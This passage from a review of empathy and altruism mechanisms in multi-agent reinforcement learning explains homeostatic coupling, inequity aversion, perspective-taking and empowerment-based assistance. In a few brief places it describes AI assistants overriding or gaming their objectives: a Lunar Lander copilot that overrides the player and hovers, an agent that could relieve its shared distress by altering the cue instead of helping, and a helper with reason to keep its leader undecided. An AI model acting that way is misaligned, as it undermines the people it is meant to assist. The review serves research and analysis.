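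None of the three tasks tests whether agents that only observe need would learn to help when helping benefits the helper. Yoshida and Man could test this by making accidents more frequent and letting them happen whether or not the partner can move. At one accident per hundred steps, help returned later would keep about half its value after discounting. If observing agents then began to rescue each other, removing the partner's ability to return the help would show whether the rescues depended only on reciprocity.

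The positive results are more informative. Agents with a coupled drive learned on their own that carrying food across a row of squares would reduce that drive. They also learned to read a partner's state without examples labelled with the partner's true energy. Their concern for the partner was built in, but they learned how to act on it and much of how to understand the partner's state.

### Cutting the link

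Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a controller that doesn't learn. It simulates the results of possible action sequences and chooses the one with the best predicted internal state for itself. Its "distress" is how far its energy is below a set point, plus λ times its partner's shortfall, so λ plays the same role as w. This distress affects other internal numbers that represent how good the agent's state is (valence) and how agitated it is (arousal).

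In a one-step test, the actor starts with an energy of 0.55, the partner has 0.20, and there is one item of food. Sanyal calculated that the actor eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to the partner when λ is higher. At λ = 0.95, passing the food leaves the actor with an energy of 0.54 and the partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 if the actor eats it.

The threshold is nine times as high as the one in the food-sharing calculation above because the tasks differ. In Sanyal's test, the food is worth 0.25 units of energy to whichever agent gets it, so b and c are about equal and w has to be close to 1. In Yoshida and Man's task, a well-fed Possessor risks only a tenth of what a hungry Partner gains. Neither threshold measures how much empathy machines need in general.

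A second test put food at one end of a corridor, the partner at the other and a hazard in the middle. The uncoupled actor fetched the food and ate it. The coupled actor carried the food across the corridor and handed it over at the ninth step. The coupled actor finished with an energy of 0.605, compared with 0.745 for the uncoupled actor, while its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

Sanyal then ran lesion experiments on the controller, like those neuroscientists run on animals. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, had no effect on helping. Switching the coupling off stopped the helping completely, and so did feeding the wrong partner's energy into the coupling channel. The wrong-partner result shows that the actor needs an accurate signal and isn't just responding to an extra number. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout.

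Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. The actor in the corridor helped at every λ tested from 0.25 to 1 when living and moving used little energy, but at none of these values when Sanyal raised that energy use to a medium or high level and also changed how much energy food provided. A stronger link to the partner's distress made no difference when the actor couldn't find a workable rescue in the time available.

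The simulation contains no randomness, so the 64 repetitions of each condition gave identical results and carry no more statistical weight than a single run. The experiment is valuable because the cause of each choice is easy to trace. It is no better than Yoshida and Man's as a test of observation, because at λ = 0 the partner's state cannot affect the actor's score. Sanyal acknowledges this and says that observation might support helping in richer systems. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that the language model Claude Opus 4.8 showed more apparent concern for other AI agents when they expressed more distress, although its internal state was not linked to theirs.

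### Learning another's pain from one's own

In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences linked two agents through something like pain. The link depends on what one agent sees of the other, and part of it is learned.

The agent first learns about pain alone, in a small grid world:

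1. It predicts where each of its moves will take it. After it hits a dangerous object, its movements go wrong, so that a command to go right may take it left. The resulting prediction error counts as pain.
2. Pain makes the agent turn from green to red.
3. The agent sees its own colour. A Hebbian learning rule then links the units that detect red to the units that produced the change of colour.
4. The units that produce the colour already have connections running back to the units for pain. After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red is enough to activate pain.

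The neural network is a spiking one, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. Some units fire when the agent itself turns red but not when it sees another agent turn red, so they distinguish the agent's own pain from another's. An agent that sees its companion get hurt therefore registers pain without turning red. This goes further than the Osaka robot that looked sad whenever it saw a sad face.

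In the rescue task, agent A is safe and agent B is on the far side of a wall with a dangerous object. B hits the object and turns red, which activates A's pain. While exploring, A touches a switch that opens the wall. B escapes and turns green, A's shared pain stops, and A treats the relief as a reward. With practice, A learns the shortest path to the switch. Feng and colleagues modelled the task on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

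They emphasise that this reward comes from inside the agent rather than from an external rule set by people. The agent does learn for itself what red means, but the designers fixed the connections between pain and colour in advance and decided that relief from pain counts as a reward, even when the pain began in another agent. Given those choices, any agent that found the switch would learn to press it. Agent A also had nothing else to do, so it gave up nothing by helping.

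In a later paper by the group, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024), agents have points to lose. Agent A earns 10 points for reaching its own target and loses 1 point per step. Relieving B's distress earns A an additional reward, which the researchers amplified so that A would tend to put helping B first. They justify this with the rule "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." They could also reduce A's empathy by inhibiting the units that represent negative emotion.

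With those units firing at 95% of their full rate, A helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. At intermediate levels, A helped when B's rescue point was near and carried on with its own task when the rescue point was far away. The condition w·b > c predicts this pattern if w is taken as the empathy setting and c as the length of the detour.

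Zhao and colleagues compare the link between empathy and altruism in their agents with a similar correlation in people. But they define an agent's altruistic preference as the empathy reward's share of its total reward, and the empathy reward rises with the empathy setting. The correlation in the agents follows from how they built the model, so it provides little evidence about whether human altruism works the same way.

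In another test, B deceived A by sometimes turning red when it was in no danger. Over ten trials, A gave useful help 124 times and unnecessary help 63 times, and reached its own target in only four trials. After the researchers made A check whether B's surroundings looked dangerous, A gave no unnecessary help and reached its target every time. Sharing B's distress gave A a reason to help, but A had to understand B's situation to know when help was needed. The researchers note that this deception was easy to detect.

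They also had three agents clear ten snowdrifts. Every agent gained 6 points for each drift that anyone removed, but the one that removed it lost 4. With full empathy, the agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average. Agents trained with a standard method to maximise only their own reward cleared 4.3, and the best of the other methods, in which agents share their rewards, cleared 6.7. The gap between 8.5 and the other results may not be due to empathy alone, because the researchers' own model cleared only 0.3 drifts with its empathy set to zero, far fewer than the ordinary selfish agents. The two kinds of agent evidently learn differently for reasons other than empathy. A selfish agent also has a reason to clear a drift when it can't rely on the others, since doing so leaves it 2 points better off than if nobody had.

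In another study by the same group, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how easily helpful behaviour can mislead. They based the task on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly and can smash vats along the way. It can also fall into a vat and get stuck, which gives it experience of the child's situation. An added empathy term rewards the agent for improving the child's situation, as the agent would judge it if it were in the child's place.

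When the occupied vat stood on the direct route to the goal, an agent without the empathy term rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in its way. It never rescued anyone when the vat stood to one side, so its rescues in the first layout could be mistaken for concern. An agent with the empathy term made the detour 99.8% of the time. Tong and colleagues also added a penalty for needless damage, and with both terms the agent nearly always left an empty vat intact when it could walk around it.

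### Is coupling anything more than a reward for the partner's welfare?

In Yoshida and Man's experiments, it is not. Substituting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

r = β(D_self,t − D_self,t+1) + w·β(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1).

Each agent's reward is its own homeostatic reward plus its partner's multiplied by a weight w. A designer could write the second term as a bonus for reducing the partner's hunger, without referring to homeostasis, and training would proceed in exactly the same way. Yoshida and Man (2024) describe coupling as a term in the individual's reward function.

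The agent's energy doesn't fall when its partner's does. In the affective condition, the partner's hunger affects the agent only through the reward, which trains the network but isn't one of its inputs. During tests of the food-sharing task, nothing inside an affective Possessor changed when its Partner became hungry. It passed food because training had made that its policy. The name "affective empathy" therefore describes the training signal better than the trained agent.

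Sanyal claims more for the newer controller, arguing that its coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus" because the partner's distress disturbs the actor's internal state before the actor scores its options. This argument has some merit, since the distress changes the actor's valence and arousal while it is choosing, which is closer to what people mean by being affected. But one component of the score is the coupled distress multiplied by −0.4, which equals −0.4 times the actor's own shortfall plus −0.4λ times the partner's, so the score does contain a term for the partner's welfare. The lesions don't distinguish the coupling from an ordinary bonus for the partner's welfare, because deleting such a bonus would abolish helping just as completely.

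An agent whose distress is coupled to another's could behave differently from one rewarded for the other's welfare if it has to detect the other's distress itself, because it may be able to relieve its own distress without helping. In the rescue task of Feng and colleagues, the sight of red sets off A's pain, so painting B green would relieve A as effectively as opening the wall. If a program rewarded A for B's actual recovery, only opening the wall would earn the reward.

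## Agents rewarded for what others are estimated to gain

A designer can reward an agent for anything its partners gain, not just for changes in their hunger, provided the agent can find out how much they gain. In most simulations, the program simply gives each agent the others' rewards. Outside a simulation, nobody has that information. People cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and car makers have no reason to reveal their vehicles' objectives to competitors.

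An agent without this access has to estimate how another is doing, and its designer has to decide how much weight to give the estimate. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, call these the cognitive and motivational parts of empathy. In the condition w·b > c, b comes from the estimate and w is the weight the designer chooses.

Researchers can study how an agent estimates what others gain separately from how it uses those estimates. In *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) assumed that each agent already knew how good every outcome was for the others, and designed only a rule for weighing those outcomes. In their example, vehicles A and B reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. Each scores 1 for going first. A scores 0.9 for waiting, but B scores only 0.8, because A is slow and B would have to wait longer. The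 product of their scores is higher if B goes first (0.9) than if A does (0.8), so A should wait. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier proposed a machine that would both work out the values of the people and other agents around it and adopt them as its own.

### Formulas for weighing others' gains

Designers usually take the weighting rule from economics or social psychology. Let x_i be how well agent i is doing and x̄ the average for the other agents. Each of these common social preferences gives a term F, which the agent adds to its own reward:

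- Added benevolence: F = α·x̄. The agent gains when the others do better on average.
- Social value orientation: F = α·(cos φ·x_i + sin φ·x̄). At an angle φ of 0° the term counts only the agent's own outcome, and at 45° it counts both equally.
- Inequity aversion: F = −α·(average of max(x_j − x_i, 0)) − β·(average of max(x_i − x_j, 0)), with both averages taken over the other agents j. The agent loses α for each point by which others are ahead of it and β for each point by which they are behind, on average.

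Unlike a benevolent agent, an inequity-averse agent puts negative weight on the other's reward when it is behind. With two agents, one that is ahead maximises (1 − β)·x_i + β·x_j, so its effective weight on the other is w = β/(1 − β). One that is behind maximises (1 + α)·x_i − α·x_j, so w = −α/(1 + α). With β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, the weight is +1/3 towards someone worse off and −1/3 towards someone better off. This agent would give up one point to help a poorer partner gain more than three points, or to make a richer one lose more than three.

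In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) described the two halves of the formula as simple models of guilt and envy. Economists had developed the formula for single decisions, and Hughes and colleagues extended it to games with many steps. In these games, x is a running total of recent rewards, because a single reward is a poor guide to who is ahead. An apple therefore counts for many steps after an agent eats it, so even a small α or β can have a large effect.

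Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in Clean Up, where agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Agents that disliked earning more than others kept the river clean. In a harvesting game, agents that disliked earning less than others punished those that took too much. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt, the dislike of earning more, works as an "early warning system" because it reduces an agent's reward as soon as the agent pulls ahead, while a selfish agent loses reward only much later, when the apples run out. These agents had direct access to everyone's rewards.

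### Imagining a change of places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had a robot estimate another's situation by imagining itself in it. They started from deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the total future reward that will follow each action. Their version adds a second network:

1. The robot acts, receives its own reward and updates the first network as usual.
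2. The program constructs an imaginary scene in which the robot and the other agent have changed places.
3. The first network estimates how good that scene would be for the robot.
4. The second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns a weighted average: β times the value of the robot's own position plus 1 − β times the value of the other's.

Here β measures selfishness. At β = 1 the robot is an ordinary learner that considers only its own position, and at β = 0.5 it counts the other's position as much as its own. The other's weight relative to the robot's own is w = (1 − β)/β, so at β = 0.25 the other's position counts three times as much as the robot's.

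In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it remained in working order. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, and the cat left the room if it was harmed. The more selfish the robot was, the more often it harmed the cat, since nothing else in the room could damage it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. They had learned that collisions were bad for robots and applied this to the cat. A penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also reduced the harm, but someone had to foresee the problem.

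In the second test, a robot and a simulated human that moved at random could collect nine batteries. The first battery an agent collected was worth 1 point, and each further one was worth 0.1 less. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would earn the two agents 7.4 together. The split was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

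The programmers hand-coded most of the perspective-taking. Their code located the other agent and constructed the swapped scene, even when the robot couldn't see the cat. Bussmann and colleagues hoped that later systems would learn to do this themselves.

### Inferring what the other wants

Changing places also assumes that the other agent wants what the learner wants. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) tried to avoid this assumption. Its example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. She can't understand why a friend is happily eating liquorice until she imagines that it is chocolate.

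EMOTE does this with an "Imagination Network". Suppose the learner collects green pellets and watches another agent go left towards a red one. The network redraws the scene so that the learner, in the other's position, would also go left. Training penalises every change to the scene, so the walls and floor tend to stay as they are. In this example, swapping the colours of the two pellets would be enough. The learner then applies its own value estimates to the redrawn scene and treats the result as the other's values. A person can check what the learner has inferred by looking at the redrawn scene. In the experiments, the network recoloured the other agent's pellets to match the learner's, but it mostly replaced the learner's pellets with bare floor, since the other agent had no interest in them.

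To turn these inferences into behaviour, the group used its earlier framework, Sympathy, which rewards the learner with a weighted average of its own reward and the other's inferred reward. A selfishness term, which depends on both agents' value estimates, sets the weights. In two games, the learner could step on a button to open a door for the other agent. It lost 1 point for doing so and didn't need to do it to win. In two others, it could harm the other agent and earn 10 points.

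Sympathy's original inference method sometimes got the other agent's rewards wrong. In one door game, it inferred that the other agent disliked the door opening, and the learner opened it less often. In one of the harming games, it failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed. EMOTE did infer this, and it harmed the other agent less often than either Sympathy or a purely selfish learner.

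The harming games required a less obvious analogy. The other agent could harm the learner while the button was off, and the learner could harm the other agent while it was on. EMOTE's redrawn scenes therefore tended to reverse the button's setting. In one game, a setting of 0 became 0.76 on average and a setting of 1 became 0.24. The learner interpreted the other agent's flight when the button was on by analogy with its own flight when the button was off.

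EMOTE learns what matters to the other agent from its behaviour, but estimates how much it matters using the learner's own values. If the friend only mildly likes liquorice, the learner may still assume she likes it as much as the learner itself loves chocolate. The method also needs a separate Imagination Network for each agent it models, and Senadeera and colleagues tested it only with other agents whose behaviour was fixed.

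### Paying those who help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, used perspective-taking to decide how much reward to give away. Their algorithm, LASE, has each agent transfer part of its reward to the others and lose whatever it transfers. Agent i gives agent j the fraction

g = (Q_actual − Q_expected) / [(N − 1)·(Q_best − Q_worst)],

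where Q is i's estimate of its own future reward and N is the number of agents. Q_actual is the estimate given what j just did, and Q_expected is the average over what j might have done. To predict j's likely actions, i converts its own view of the scene into an estimate of what j sees. If g comes out negative, i gives nothing.

Suppose four agents are playing Clean Up, and agent i expects 6 points if agent j cleans and 2 if j picks apples. If i thinks the two equally likely, Q_expected is 4, and when j cleans, i gives it (6 − 4)/(3 × 4), or one sixth of its reward. If i had been 90% sure that j would clean, Q_expected would be 5.6 and the gift only one thirtieth. Because the gift grows with how far the value of j's action exceeds i's expectation, the predictable cleaner gets a fifth of what the unpredictable one does. When Kong and colleagues made agents treat all of a partner's actions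 as equally likely, gifts in Clean Up did rise.

Four LASE agents divided the work in Clean Up so that one did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the apples, but the other three gave it some of their rewards. The group scored 0.802 on a scale where 1 means equal incomes. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward earned more together but scored 0.496. In another experiment, one LASE agent played with three self-interested learners, and its gifts got one of them to clean. In the same position, an agent trained to maximise the group's total did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

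LASE also gave more to a scripted partner that always cleaned than to one that never did. Kong and colleagues see this as sensible protection against exploitation, which it is for an agent among strangers. They call the mechanism empathy, but in the terms used here it is closer to reciprocity, because g measures how useful j has been to i, not how well j is doing. An agent stuck in a corner and unable to clean would receive nothing, however little reward it had. The cleaner also has a selfish reason to clean, because the others give it reward.

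### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues kept the standard social preferences and only replaced the rewards that agents would normally read from one another with estimates. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the same model to another agent's experience to estimate the reward it would have earned in the other's place.

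An agent can recognise an experience in another agent only if it has had that experience itself. An agent that has settled into cleaning the river may stop eating apples and gradually forget how rewarding they are. Mohamed and colleagues therefore store up to 2,048 of each agent's own experiences of reward or penalty, and keep training the model on them.

An agent can use these estimates in its reward or in the update that changes its policy. In the reward, it adds a social term such as benevolence or inequity aversion. For the update, the agent scores each action by how much better or worse things went afterwards than it expected. An action becomes more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Mohamed and colleagues' second method adds similar scores for the other agents, which each agent calculates from its own reward model and expectations. If an agent eats the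 last apples in a patch, so that none will grow back, the others' prospects get worse and their scores turn negative. This makes the agent less likely to strip a patch again, even though its reward for the apples is unchanged.

Mohamed and colleagues tested both methods in three games:

- In Escape Room, each agent can stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever costs 1 point. With five agents, at least three must pull in the same step to open the door, and everyone at the door then gets 10.
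- In Clean Up, five agents share a river and an orchard for 1,000 steps. Each apple is worth 1.
- In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby and never regrow in an empty patch. An agent can also fire a beam, which costs it 1 point and any agent it hits 50.

### When pulling the lever becomes worthwhile

The highest possible total reward in Escape Room with five agents is 17, because three agents lose 1 each by pulling a lever and the two at the door gain 10 each. A selfish agent never has a reason to pull a lever, since only the agents at the door gain.

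The weight needed to change this can be calculated from the payoffs, though Mohamed and colleagues do not do so. Suppose two agents are pulling and two are waiting at the door. If the fifth pulls too, it loses 1 point and the others gain 20 between them, or 5 on average. Under added benevolence, pulling is worthwhile when 5α > 1, or α > 0.2. In the notation of w·b > c, b is 20 and c is 1, so w, the weight on each point anyone else gains, must exceed 0.05. Social value orientation at 45° needs a larger α, about 0.35, because that formula also gives extra weight to the agent's own loss.

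The experiments fit this arithmetic. Agents given the true rewards and an α of 1 reached 17. Agents whose reward used estimates, with an α of 0.1, half the threshold, earned nothing. The low α may not be the only cause, because agents that had never got out had no experience of the door's reward and so could not recognise it when another agent was at the door.

Even a large weight doesn't guarantee success. An agent that pulls alone loses a point and helps nobody, so five benevolent agents can all stay where they are. If four pull, only one can leave and the total falls to 6. The threshold barely changes with group size, and is about 0.18 for twelve agents when six must pull. Yet in groups of twelve, the agents that used benevolence in the policy update earned nothing. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the update averages over all the other agents, so the effect of any one of them is too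 weak to learn from.

### Results in the three games

The table gives average results over eight training runs. The plain learners use the same training method, PPO, without a social preference.

| Learner | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
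| benevolence, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

The plain learners never learned to pull the lever and rarely cleaned the river, but agents that estimated one another's rewards learned to do both. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents that used these estimates in their updates reached nearly twice the plain learners' total and ate their apples about four times later on average.

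In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents harvested more when they used estimates of others' rewards than when they used the true rewards. Estimates can't be more accurate than the truth, so most of the difference probably comes from the look-ahead, which credits each agent with what it is likely to earn soon. The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so they treated an agent that had just eaten an apple as far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner too. A strong penalty for being ahead made them stop eating altogether, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak one. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the harvest of the agents that used estimates, which implies that without it they would have harvested less than the agents with true rewards.

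The look-ahead can also ruin cooperation. When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map, inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up. They estimated one another's rewards almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but they misjudged one another's prospects from views of unfamiliar parts of the map and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Putting benevolence in the policy update still produced about 1,280 apples.

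In Commons Harvest, the envy part of inequity aversion was very harmful. Agents that knew the true rewards could always see who was ahead, and in some runs they fired at one another until the group's total reward was far below zero. The average was −1,935, plus or minus 4,576, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss.

A fair result in Commons Harvest is no evidence that agents are concerned for others. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents whose extra term only rescaled their own reward. These agents collected 302 points, their poorest member earned 31, and they scored highest of all on a measure of how high and equal incomes were.

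### Who bears the cost

The agents shared the 1,530 apples in the table very unequally. The richest agent ate a third of them and did almost no cleaning. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout training.

Simple benevolence does not penalise inequality, because it adds up the others' gains and counts an apple the same whether it goes to the richest of them or the poorest. An agent that cleans and gets no apples can still be maximising its objective, because the others are eating. When the reward used estimates of the others' rewards instead of the true values, benevolence produced 1,512 apples and again left one agent with none, so estimating does not by itself make a group fairer.

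In the inequity-averse group with the look-ahead, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group collected about 12% fewer apples than the most productive benevolent group, but its poorest agent got 252.

In the Escape Room groups that reached a total of 17 points, the same two agents left in every episode with 10 points each, and the same three lost a point each time. To spread the losses, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of what it and the others had earned in past episodes, based on its own estimates. An agent that had been ahead then valued its new gains less. With this record, an inequity-averse group of five shared the lever in all eight runs, and its worst-off member gained about 1.3 points per episode, though the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

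The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time. If the agents chose independently, exactly three would pull about 18% of the time (10 × 0.35³ × 0.65²), which matches the observed rate. A shared ledger of everyone's true earnings did not help in a similar group. It showed who had given up reward before, but the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

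### When others want something else

In these three games, every agent gets the same reward for the same event. To test unequal rewards, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the rest. An agent that judges others by its own rewards cannot detect this difference.

The estimating agents still shared more evenly than those given the true rewards. Under benevolence, the poorest agent earned 101 points with estimates and 1 with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, it earned 224 and 117. But in every group, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return. Even the agents given the true rewards did not act on this difference in values, so, as Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't show whether projecting one's own values would mislead an agent that would otherwise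 act on it.

It was also an easy test, because all five agents liked apples. Projection is more dangerous when something good for one agent is bad for another. Someone who loves chocolate and knows nothing about dogs may poison a dog by sharing a bar with it. In the condition w·b > c, her estimate of b is positive, but its true value is negative. Raising w increases the harm, because the more she cares about the dog, the more chocolate she will give it.

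Bussmann and colleagues recognised this problem. They note that a robot benefits from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat does not. A robot following the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would want them to treat us, would send the cat to the socket. The researchers suggest moving towards a "platinum rule" of treating others as they themselves want. A robot could learn what others want from their behaviour, or from a signal that something has hurt them. They also suggest a more cautious "silver rule", under which the robot would project only its own harms onto others. This would have protected the cat from collisions without sending it to the socket.

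EMOTE is a step towards the platinum rule because it infers values from what others do. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them. If EMOTE saw the toddler in the earlier example reach for bleach, it would infer that bleach is good for toddlers. A robot that bleach had once damaged would keep the bottle away if it judged the child by its own experience. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a learner start with its own reward model and correct it using others' behaviour. This would help when others differ from the learner, as the dog does, but could make the robot worse at protecting the toddler.

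### Where the weight comes from

The agents in these experiments learned about one another, but in every case the researchers decided how the agents' estimates would affect their behaviour, much as Yoshida and Man set the weight in homeostatic coupling. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned what apples and open doors were worth and applied this to their neighbours, and the learning agent in EMOTE inferred that another agent valued its pellets much as the learner valued its own. However, Bussmann and colleagues set β themselves, and Kong and colleagues wrote the gift formula. Although the gifts change with experience, the agents cannot learn a different rule for giving.

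Mohamed and colleagues chose their weights by trying many settings. For Clean Up with five agents, they compared 108 settings, including some controls, and picked those that produced the largest harvest or the best combination of large and equal incomes. Selecting for the harvest alone produced a group that left an agent with almost nothing. Their view of what makes a good group therefore shaped the agents through both the formula and the choice of setting. Other researchers have let simulated evolution choose such social rewards, which leaves less of that decision to the designer.

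Built-in concern can also be hard to find. Mohamed and colleagues put benevolence into the policy update and left each agent's reward entirely selfish. Someone who read only the reward function might conclude that the agents' restraint in Commons Harvest was emergent, so finding the source of concern requires reading the learning rule as well.

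## Agents rewarded for increasing what others can do

An agent that misjudges what others want can harm them by trying to help, as when a chocolate lover gives chocolate to a dog. To avoid having to guess, some researchers reward an agent for increasing what someone else is able to do, because a person with more options is more likely to get what she wants, whatever that is.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that tried to increase her options would open both B and C. It would leave A closed because she can't fit through it, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

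A wrong guess can also prevent the robot from discovering its mistake. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, heavy blocks trapped a person, and only the assistant could move them. An assistant that guessed her goal sometimes put a block on top of it. She then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made any progress before the run ended at 1,000 steps.

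### Measuring what someone can do

The usual measure of a person's options is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is based on the mutual information between a person's actions A and the state S that she ends up in:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about where she will end up, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what she did. Her empowerment is the highest value of I that any way of choosing her actions could produce.

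Suppose a woman is in a lift with four buttons, each for a different room, and presses them equally often. Before we know which button she pressed, the four rooms are equally likely, so H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we know the button, we know the room, so H(S | A) = 0 and I = 2 bits. If the lift is stuck, every button leaves her in the same room and her empowerment is 0. An assistant that repairs the lift therefore raises her empowerment from 0 to 2 bits without knowing where she wants to go.

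Researchers have also used simpler related measures, such as the number of states a person can reach or the entropy H(S) alone. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that the person's actual behaviour produces, rather than the maximum that any behaviour could produce. These measures can give different results, as the lift example shows.

| Lift | Rooms she can reach | Entropy H(S) | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
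|---|---|---|---|---|
| stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| works, and she presses all buttons equally often | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| works, and she always presses the same button | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ignores the buttons and picks a room at random | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that counted rooms or measured entropy would accept the random lift, although the woman has no control over it. Effective empowerment is low for a woman who always wants the same room, even if she always gets there.

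### Help without a guess

Du and colleagues compared an assistant that maximised empowerment with one that guessed the person's goal. They ran 100 trials of each with the blocks described above. The table shows how often the person reached her goal and the average number of steps she took when she did.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
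| guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| treats every space as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Guessing the goal worked best when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise it often failed, while the empowering assistant always succeeded but took longer. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that had mistakenly obstructed the goal with a block could switch to empowerment and move the block away.

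They also tested the method with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learning "copilot" could change the player's commands. It earned reward for landing between the flags, but it couldn't see them and had to rely on the player's last 20 commands. One version also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so the program simulated ten random continuations and measured how much the craft's final position varied. Each participant played 50 rounds with each copilot.

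Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. The method is meant to increase control, but the rise in players' ratings of their own control, from 3.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters.

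When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing a landing. It probably did this because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, and landing gives up most of those options. People often want to do things that close off other possibilities, and an assistant rewarded only for keeping options open will get in their way.

### Altruism through choice

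In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded an agent according to how much choice another agent, the "leader", had. They measured choice by the number of states the leader can reach within a certain number of steps, by the entropy of where it will be, or by the entropy of its next action. An assistant can estimate choice just by watching what the leader does, whereas to calculate empowerment it needs a simulator in which it can try out actions for the leader.

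In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a narrow passage, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future held the door open in the first test and kept the passage clear in the second. But a helper that looked only a short way ahead and still gave high weight to later rewards blocked the passage, because the leader would have few options in a dead end.

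Du and colleagues' method did worse in these tests, and none of the three settings that Franzmeyer and colleagues report worked in both. The agent opened the door only when it was set to look three steps ahead, but at that setting it also blocked the passage.

In larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's choice only by the entropy of its next action. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it. The leader had already learned to forage with a cooperative partner. A new partner, rewarded only for how much choice the leader had, learned to help it almost as well as a partner that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice changes at every moment, while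 the shared reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader.

These results are impressive for agents that never knew the leader's goal. But in both larger games, the program calculated the leader's choice directly from the leader's own policy, so they don't show that a helper could manage by observation alone. The measure is also high when the leader is undecided. A leader with several apples nearby scores high because it might go to any of them, but it would score low if it knew exactly which one it wanted, however free it was. A helper rewarded in this way could therefore have a reason to keep the leader undecided.

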